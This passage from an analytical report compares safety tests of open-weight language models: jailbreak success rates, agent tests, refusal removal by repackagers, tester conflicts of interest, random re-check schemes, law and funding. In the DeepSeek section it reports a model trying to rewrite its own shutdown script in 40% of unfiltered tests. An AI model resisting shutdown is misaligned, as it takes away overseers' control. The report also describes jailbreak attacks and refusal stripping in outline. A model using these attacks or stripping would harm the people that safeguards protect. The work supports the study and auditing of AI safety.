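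Comparisons between open and closed models also mix the effects of weights and filters. CAISI ran the safeguard tests on closed US models with their companies' filters switched on, and on open-weight models with no added filters. This matches what users would get if they ran the open models themselves, but it doesn't show that the closed models' weights are safer. Superagent suspects that filters explain most of Claude's advantage under attack, but it did not test Claude without them.

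### Tests that rank many models

Four other projects each compare several models with one method, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting how any one model will behave in use.

Cisco's 2025 study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, covered eight open-weight models. Single-prompt attacks succeeded 6% to 22% of the time, and attacks over longer conversations succeeded 26% to 93% of the time. Cisco drew the 1,024 single prompts at random from its private database. For the conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, wrote the attacks and scored the answers. Cisco warns that replication "may not be straightforward or yield identical outcomes", and no one without the prompts can reproduce the study exactly.

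The number of conversations is unclear. Cisco reports 499 conversations "across all models", but it describes trying five strategies for each of 96 harmful goals, which would take 480 conversations for one model. So 499 is probably the number per model. If it were the total, each model would have had only about 62 conversations, and the rates would be much less certain.

Cisco found that 6.35% of single prompts succeeded against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and says this aligns closely with OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, in which the model refused 96.0% to 98.2% of the time. Both failure rates are low, but Cisco's is higher than the 1.8% to 4.0% implied by OpenAI's figures. Sampling error alone doesn't explain the gap, since it would put Cisco's rate between about 5% and 8%. The tests used different prompts, so both results could be correct. In longer conversations, Cisco's rate for the same model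 was 39.66%.

In Cisco's tests, Google's Gemma 3 1B was the best at resisting attacks in long conversations. Cisco attributes this to Google's attention to safety, but the model's size may also explain it. Gemma 3 1B was by far the smallest model in the study, and a model that can't follow a long conversation may fail to give the attacker what they want.

Arena, a company that grew out of a Berkeley research project, tested models as agents, which can use tools as well as write answers. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Arena chose 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations between users and AI, so its prompts are closer to real use than AdvBench's. It ran each request five times on 15 open-weight models, in an environment cut off from the internet, and used other models to score the results.

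On average, the models complied with requests in 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had the lowest rate, 3.6%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash the highest, 44.2%. An average of 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five runs, compared with 68.3% for M3.1 Flash. If every request had the same 44.2% chance with M3.1 Flash, about 95% would have succeeded at least once, so the model must have refused some requests consistently and complied with others most of the time.

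Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases, the model used a tool before finally refusing. A judge that read only the final message would record a refusal, even though the agent had started on the task. Superagent found a similar mismatch between a model's reasoning and its final answer.

Gray Swan publishes benchmark scores and runs contests in which people try to break models for prizes. In its contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan counts each message from a user as an attempt, so someone who breaks a model with their tenth message has a success rate of 10%. Cisco would count the same conversation as one success out of one. A model with an 11% rate in the contest could therefore be as easy to break as one with a 90% rate in Cisco's study.

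The fourth project is the Safety Index, introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). It combines four public evaluations with one that the company wrote, which tests whether refusals hold under common attacks. The score counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. If it counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would rank first. Because the score combines the two, models with different refusal rates can score the same, so a user worried about misuse also needs to see the refusal rate separately.

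Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally without safety filters and tests closed models through their makers' services, much as CAISI does. This makes its index one of the better guides to how a downloaded model will behave. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and ideology.

### Results from the people who change the models

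CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds specialised models for finance and other regulated industries, trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and tested whether it had inherited that model's political censorship. It had not, according to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026). When asked about Uyghur detention camps, one of DeepSeek's models responded that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model described evidence for them.

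CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts, each with a question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. The second question helps distinguish censorship from a general reluctance to answer. Models from four companies judged the answers, so the result doesn't depend on one company's view of the subject. These precautions are stronger than those most repackagers take.

The result covers only one original model and one derivative. CTGT did not test requests that would normally trigger safety refusals, so the experiment doesn't show whether Albergotti is right to suggest that if censorship is easy to remove, other guardrails are too. CTGT also sells distilled models, though not ones based on Chinese models, and would benefit if customers worried less about distillation. Albergotti had exclusive early access to the paper and mentions no rerun by anyone outside CTGT.

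Repackagers who advertise models without refusals make the opposite claim. Suppose one reports on a model card that its model answered 320 out of 320 harmful requests. If the requests were independent random draws from a larger set, the repackager could say with 95% confidence that the model would answer at least 99% of that set. An outsider with the prompts and settings could check the count in an hour or two, and a few clear refusals would cast doubt on it.

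The check would also need to establish what "answered" means. If it means only "did not refuse", the 320 could include many useless answers like those Souly and colleagues found.

### The reports side by side

The table shows who arranged each test, what the testers ran and how much an outsider can check.

| Test | Arranged or paid for by | What the testers ran | Requests and judge | Open to outsiders | Main result |
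|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling, four outside testers (Thinking Machines) | Thinking Machines | Early access before release | Not given | The company's summary | No meaningful added risk over existing open models |
| gpt-oss-120b (Wallace and colleagues) | OpenAI, partly with SecureBio | Near-final version and altered copies | Biology and hacking tests, mostly of skill | Paper and some of the tests; altered weights private | Little added risk over existing open models |
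| GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | US government | Downloaded 8-bit weights | 30 hacking requests, a biology set and 10 exploit tasks; models graded the answers to requests | Exploit tasks public, other prompts private | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests and no exploit tasks |
| GLM-5.2, SaferAI (The Next Web) | SaferAI | Not specified in the news account | Hacking and biology tasks; judge not specified | News account | Refused none |
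| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Struppek and colleagues) | FAR.AI | DeepSeek's service | Number and judge not given | Outline of the method | 0% on direct requests, 98–100% under attack |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and three others, Superagent (Ubicloud) | Ubicloud | Hosted services | Nine test sets of 10 to 860 items, each with its own scorer; adaptive attacks | Mostly public test sets; a few answers quoted | Open models lost far more ground than Claude under adaptive attack |
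| Eight open models (*Death by a Thousand Prompts*) | Cisco | Hosted services or local copies | 1,024 prompts and 499 conversations; a model judged | Prompts private | 6–22% for single prompts, 26–93% for conversations |
| 15 open models, Arena (凤凰网科技) | Arena | Agents in an offline environment | 735 requests, five runs each; other models judged | Ranking and method | 15% of runs on average |
| November contest (Gray Swan) | Gray Swan | 24 models | Attacks written by contestants | Scores public | 0.3–11.4% per message |
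| Safety Index (Artificial Analysis) | Artificial Analysis | Open models locally, closed ones hosted | Four public evaluations and one of its own | Scores and the four public evaluations | A combined score for refusing harmful and answering harmless requests |
| Distilled model, CTGT (Albergotti) | CTGT | Its own model and the DeepSeek original | 152 pairs of prompts; models from four companies judged | News account of the paper | Censorship did not carry over |

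Most of the percentages in the last column measure different quantities, so a gap between two rows does not show that either tester made a mistake. The sharpest apparent conflict is between FAR.AI's 0% and Superagent's 29.5% on direct requests to DeepSeek V4 Pro. A fairly easy way to settle it would be to send both sets of prompts to the downloaded weights and score all the answers with one judge. If the gap remained, the difference in requests would explain it; otherwise, the cause would be the service or the scoring.

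Superagent's first test is the easiest of these to rerun, because most of its test sets are public and the post identifies the scorers. But Superagent did not publish all the models' answers with its report, and neither did CAISI, Cisco or FAR.AI. Outsiders therefore can't rescore these results as they can the 46 security assistant answers published by skyuu72, a much smaller repackager with a budget under $200.

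## Who checks the testers

Almost everyone who publishes a safety result for an open-weight model would prefer one number to another. This preference affects which mistakes they look for, though it doesn't in itself make the numbers wrong. Honest testers with opposite interests can therefore make opposite errors. For example, a repackager who expects no harmful answers will probably check the chat template and the judge before publishing if the test finds 30, but has much less reason to check anything if it finds none.

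There is little direct research on how such interests affect AI safety results, and the best evidence comes from another industry. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### What each tester stands to gain

Most repackagers probably gain downloads and a reputation rather than money. They risk little, because they can open a new account if someone exposes a false result. Neglect is more likely than fraud, because it is easier to publish no result than to fake one, or to test one build and let readers assume the others are similar.

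Publishers of models without refusals benefit from a high harm score, so a judge that counts every non-refusal as harmful helps them. Repackagers who advertise safety benefit when a judge misses harmful answers. An outsider should therefore check which way a judge tends to err and whether that helps the publisher. Results that go against the publisher's interest deserve more trust. For example, if the publisher of an "uncensored" model reports that it still refuses a third of harmful requests, there is little reason to doubt the result.

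A hosting company can save money by compressing a model more heavily, and it could lose customers if a test exposed weaker refusals. The company also controls the service that outsiders test, whereas a repackager has no control over a file once someone has downloaded it.

Companies that sell security products, such as Cisco, benefit when customers believe that models are unsafe without extra protection. They could publish their prompts to answer suspicions that they exaggerate the risk, but a private collection of attacks may be one of their main assets.

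Testers who work for a developer usually want more work from it. Credit rating agencies can have the same incentive. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

Public institutes sell nothing, but they depend on companies for access to closed models, and their governments have interests of their own. CAISI, for example, is a US agency that compares Chinese models with American ones. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes CAISI and Britain's AISI as testing partners whose work improved OpenAI's systems. A partner could find it harder than an outsider to publish a harsh result. An institute needs no permission to test an open-weight model, so at least the pressure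 over access disappears.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so it could shop around for a lenient one. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

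Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different system. They left 240 randomly chosen plants under the old rules. For another 233, they assigned the auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days later. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks most closely earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

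The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because an auditor who reported very low pollution would attract more attention.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report false compliance. The rate fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the old and new rules. The new incentives therefore changed how existing auditors behaved, rather than only attracting more honest ones.

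Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mainly at the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so these plants risked the most from an accurate report.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts support each other, because a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and auditors could still win business by being lenient if they weren't randomly assigned. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator reformed the system in 2015 and now requires random assignment.

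### What carries over to AI testing

The original Gujarat system resembles the way many AI developers arrange outside tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes AI safety claims for relying entirely on companies' own tests or on testers the companies select. That fairly describes much of the testing before release, but it is too strong for open-weight models, since CAISI, SaferAI and FAR.AI have all tested some on their own initiative.

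Back-checks should work even better on downloaded models than on factories. A plant's emissions can change from day to day, so the colleges had to visit soon after the auditor. A model file with a known hash doesn't change, so a second tester can rerun the test years later without a site visit.

Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. Gujarat had legal limits and standard ways of measuring pollution, so auditors and back-checkers agreed on what counted as a violation. AI testers have no agreed limit and use different judges, so anyone organising back-checks would have to choose the judge and the scoring rule in advance.

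Random assignment also helps little when a repackager tests its own model or doesn't test at all. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, yet only about 70% of the plants in the study submitted one in a given year, partly because some disputed that the rule applied to them. A repackager usually faces no comparable penalty for skipping or failing a test. The fall in pollution is therefore the result least likely to carry over to repackaged models. More accurate reports might help users choose a safer build without leading any repackager to improve one.

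Another difference is that plants press auditors to report too little pollution, while some AI testers gain by reporting too much harm. Duflo and colleagues considered the danger that an auditor would demand money from a plant in exchange for not filing a bad report, and they expected that assigning auditors at a fixed fee would prevent this. A company that publishes an alarming test and sells the remedy has a milder version of this conflict of interest. A fixed fee would not remove it, because the company profits from later sales.

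### Checking a few results at random

A back-check scheme doesn't need to rerun every test. Suppose a share $q$ of published results are wrong, a rerun exposes an error with probability $d$, and someone reruns $k$ results chosen at random from a large collection. The chance of exposing at least one error is

$$1-(1-qd)^k.$$

If 10% of results are wrong, 20 reruns have an 88% chance of exposing at least one, provided a rerun always reveals the error. The table shows what happens when errors are rarer or harder to detect.

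| Share of results that are wrong | 20 reruns, every error detectable | 20 reruns, half detected | 60 reruns, every error detectable | 60 reruns, half detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 64% | Over 99% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 40% | 95% | 78% |
| 1% | 18% | 10% | 45% | 26% |

It may be more realistic to assume that checks detect half the errors. When a card reports a rate of zero but the true rate is 1%, the paired test on 520 prompts detects the error only about 42% of the time. A rerun with the same faulty judge may never detect it.

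Reruns can also raise false alarms. If the comparison wrongly flags 5% of correct results, 18 correct results have a 60% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The organisers should investigate a flagged result before they accuse anyone.

Twenty reruns without a problem would be only modest evidence that published results are generally right, because the 95% upper limit on the share of detectably wrong results would still be 14%, by the calculation used for clean safety tests.

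Random checks deter some publishers more than others. If someone reruns 20 of 200 results, a repackager with one false result has a 90% chance that it won't be checked. A repackager with ten false results has about a two-thirds chance that at least one will be rerun. To deter a single false result, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain, or 20 times if reruns miss half the errors. A large publisher with a reputation to protect may face a loss of that size, but a new anonymous account does not.

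The organisers could improve the odds by drawing popular builds more often. Downloads are concentrated, as Longpre and colleagues found, so a few reruns of the biggest publishers' builds would cover far more users than the same number spread evenly over two million models. The organisers should still draw some less popular builds, or small publishers would know that nobody would check them.

### Terms for outside assessors

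Most current rules for outside testers concern closed models, where the developer decides who gets access. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, under the principles OpenAI published in September 2026, developers would get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them and could request redactions.

Delaying publication of a flaw in a closed model can protect users, because the developer can change the service before attackers read about the flaw. A delay helps much less once a model's weights are public, because a corrected release leaves existing copies unchanged and every repackager would have to rebuild its own version. Users would also not know about the problem during the delay. A delay therefore makes most sense before release, and any delay after release should be short, with a fixed end date.

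In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks of access from early December and accept no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant further access, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

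Transluce keeps editorial control, will disclose which requests OpenAI declined, and will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These protections are useful, but the public will have to take some of the evidence on trust. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

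The table compares these terms with the Gujarat systems and with a rerun of a downloaded model.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Transluce at OpenAI | Rerun of a downloaded build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | The plant | Random draw | OpenAI and Transluce, by agreement | Anyone can volunteer |
| Who pays | The plant | Central pool | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | The tester or a sponsor |
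| Power over the report | The plant could make payment depend on it | None through payment | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models | None for the repackager |
| Who can repeat the test | The regulator, but oversight was weak | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings | Nobody without the same access | Anyone with the file, prompts and settings |

Evaluators have proposed stricter terms. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to the companies building the most advanced models. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. They would allow only temporary redactions that protect certain interests, such as security and privacy. The pilot meets their condition that pay must not depend on the findings,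 but it gives evaluators less access than they ask for. Its ban on results about internal models also looks broader than the redactions they would accept.

The Forum is a network of evaluators, so its members have a stake in these rules. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The letter's signatories include the heads of FAR.AI, SaferAI and Artificial Analysis. They know which restrictions hinder testing, but they also gain if companies must hire or admit more testers.

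In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps. One checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or is negotiating for a job there, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

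METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, assessed Anthropic in November 2026. According to Bak-Coleman, one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR does not seem to have hidden it.

Another gap is that AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so, though evaluators must disclose a rival's stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. These cases show weaknesses in the checklist, but they do not show that a conflict changed any finding.

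Much of this is unnecessary for a repackaged model, because an outsider can download it. But the person doing the rerun should still disclose who paid for it, any recent or prospective work for the repackager or its competitors, and whether they sell a rival model or a security product. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), adds that evaluators should share enough for others to replicate their work where feasible. For a small open-weight model, this is nearly always feasible unless the prompts are dangerous or must stay private.

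### What the law requires of repackagers

The main AI safety laws have little effect on a typical repackager. Chae and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act require developers to disclose safety risks, but mainly for models trained with very large amounts of computing. The thresholds are $10^{25}$ operations in the EU and $10^{26}$ in California.

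An eight-billion-parameter model is far below both thresholds. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about $7\times10^{23}$ operations, less than a tenth of the EU threshold.

The EU also places lighter duties on providers of smaller general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained the models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider too only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

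For Llama 3.1 8B, a third is about $2.4\times10^{23}$ operations. The project behind skyuu72's security assistant cost under $200. If a high-end graphics card rents for $2 an hour, $200 buys 100 hours, or fewer than $4\times10^{20}$ operations even at full speed. The project therefore used less than 1/600 of the amount that would make its creator a provider.

Quantizers are even further from the threshold, because the rule counts training compute and ordinary quantization involves no training. A repackager who only compresses a model would therefore almost certainly fall outside the rule, although compression can remove most of a model's refusals. The amount of training compute used to change a model is a poor guide to how the change affects safety.

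The invented 4-bit build also falls below California's threshold. Very large models are less clear-cut, because California counts a developer's later fine-tuning together with the original training. Someone who fine-tunes a model already above $10^{26}$ operations might need legal advice, but very few repackagers do this.

A developer could try to require testing through its licence, but most choose licences that don't. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models used permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let anyone change and republish a model with few conditions. Some developers, including Meta, write their own licences with restrictions on use, but these may be hard to enforce. US courts are often sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link, it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights, and developers have few ways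 to find out what people do with a downloaded file.

### DeepSeek's separate approval for open weights

Some developers set rules for their own releases. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warned that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, because the industry had no common standard. DeepSeek's new policy is one company's attempt to decide when to release weights.

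DeepSeek published the policy on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model now needs one approval for DeepSeek's hosted service and another for release as open weights. Before releasing weights, the company will test the model, without the service's safety filters, for risks involving cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

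Testing a model separately, without its provider's filters, can give different results. ChinaTechNews cites an outside evaluation by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

DeepSeek sorts models into three levels in each area. A model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model can go through the standard release process. One that matches or beats it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval from an ethics committee of at least seven members. When a model reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek will release the weights only if it can document a safety margin below its critical thresholds.

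Because this comparison uses existing models as the baseline, DeepSeek's standard process covers more dangerous models whenever another company releases a more dangerous open-weight model. The total risk might keep rising even if each release adds little beyond what is already available.

DeepSeek requires its testing and release teams to be independent of each other, but both are part of the company. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it has not committed to publishing its full safety analysis for the most capable models. So Özcan and colleagues' complaint that nobody can verify whether companies follow their safety frameworks still applies, at least until the weights are public and outsiders can run their own tests.

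DeepSeek will add a statement to each model card describing the risks it evaluated and why it released the model. This may be the most useful part for repackagers, who could cite the statement as a baseline, though not as an assessment of their own builds.

### Accredited auditors or open reruns

According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a US clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies and pay them from industry fees. The Gujarat reform combined assignment and central funding with random back-checks. Back-checks are not among the proposal's four main recommendations and would be a valuable addition.

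Accredited auditors can do things that volunteers can't. A developer might show them training data, internal test results or an unreleased model, and they can use dangerous prompts without publishing them. An accrediting body can also require minimum skills and remove auditors who do poor work.

Gujarat shows the risk of relying on accreditation alone, since its auditors were certified when they produced the 29% false-compliance rate. The reform also used certified auditors, and it worked once someone other than the audited companies chose, paid and checked them. The case for accreditation therefore depends on those safeguards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A system that let companies buy certificates from lenient auditors would have that effect.

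Open reruns don't depend on any one tester's honesty. A rival, a security company and a university can all test the same file, and a fourth party can investigate if their results disagree. The testers may all have conflicts of interest, but those conflicts will often favor different results.

The strongest objection to relying on volunteers to reproduce results is that nobody has to do it. Volunteers will choose famous models or suspicious-looking results and leave most repackaged builds unchecked. Some will also make mistakes and wrongly accuse a repackager. Supporters can reply that published answers and logs make such mistakes easy to correct, and that a small random sample is enough to find widespread errors. But someone has to organise a random sample, so this reply holds only if an institution supports the volunteers.

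Open reruns are the better place to start for repackaged models because the file is public, the test is usually small, and there are far too many builds for formal audits. Accredited auditors are more useful for checking the developers of the most capable models, where important evidence is private. The EU is considering evaluators mainly for these developers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* concerns models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable ones.

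### Who would pay for reruns

Rerunning safety tests would cost much more in people's time than in computing. Kadadekar's tests took roughly an hour of GPU time per build, so at $2 an hour, 1,000 similar reruns would cost about $2,000. If someone spent two hours on each rerun setting it up, reading flagged answers and writing to the repackager, 1,000 would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Larger models and adaptive attacks would add to the cost.

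Existing funding proposals focus on developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient, and suggests that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. A common fund makes a tester's income less dependent on any one company's results, as the central pool did in Gujarat. But the industry would still have influence over the budget, and companies that build their own models have little reason to pay for tests of versions modified by others.

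Charging repackagers for reruns would probably backfire. Most earn little or nothing from their models, and few publish safety results. Even fewer would publish if they might have to pay for a rerun. Letting repackagers choose and pay the people who rerun their tests would also recreate the original Gujarat system.

Hosting companies and model-sharing sites are better placed to pay, because they benefit when users trust the models they offer. They would have to give up control over the money and the choice of builds, since a site that picked which models to rerun could leave out its most popular ones. A public institute or a university could choose the builds at random and publish every result, including failed reruns. The whole scheme would cost about one salary a year, so a government could also fund it, which would avoid the sites' conflict of interest but leave the budget open to political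 pressure.
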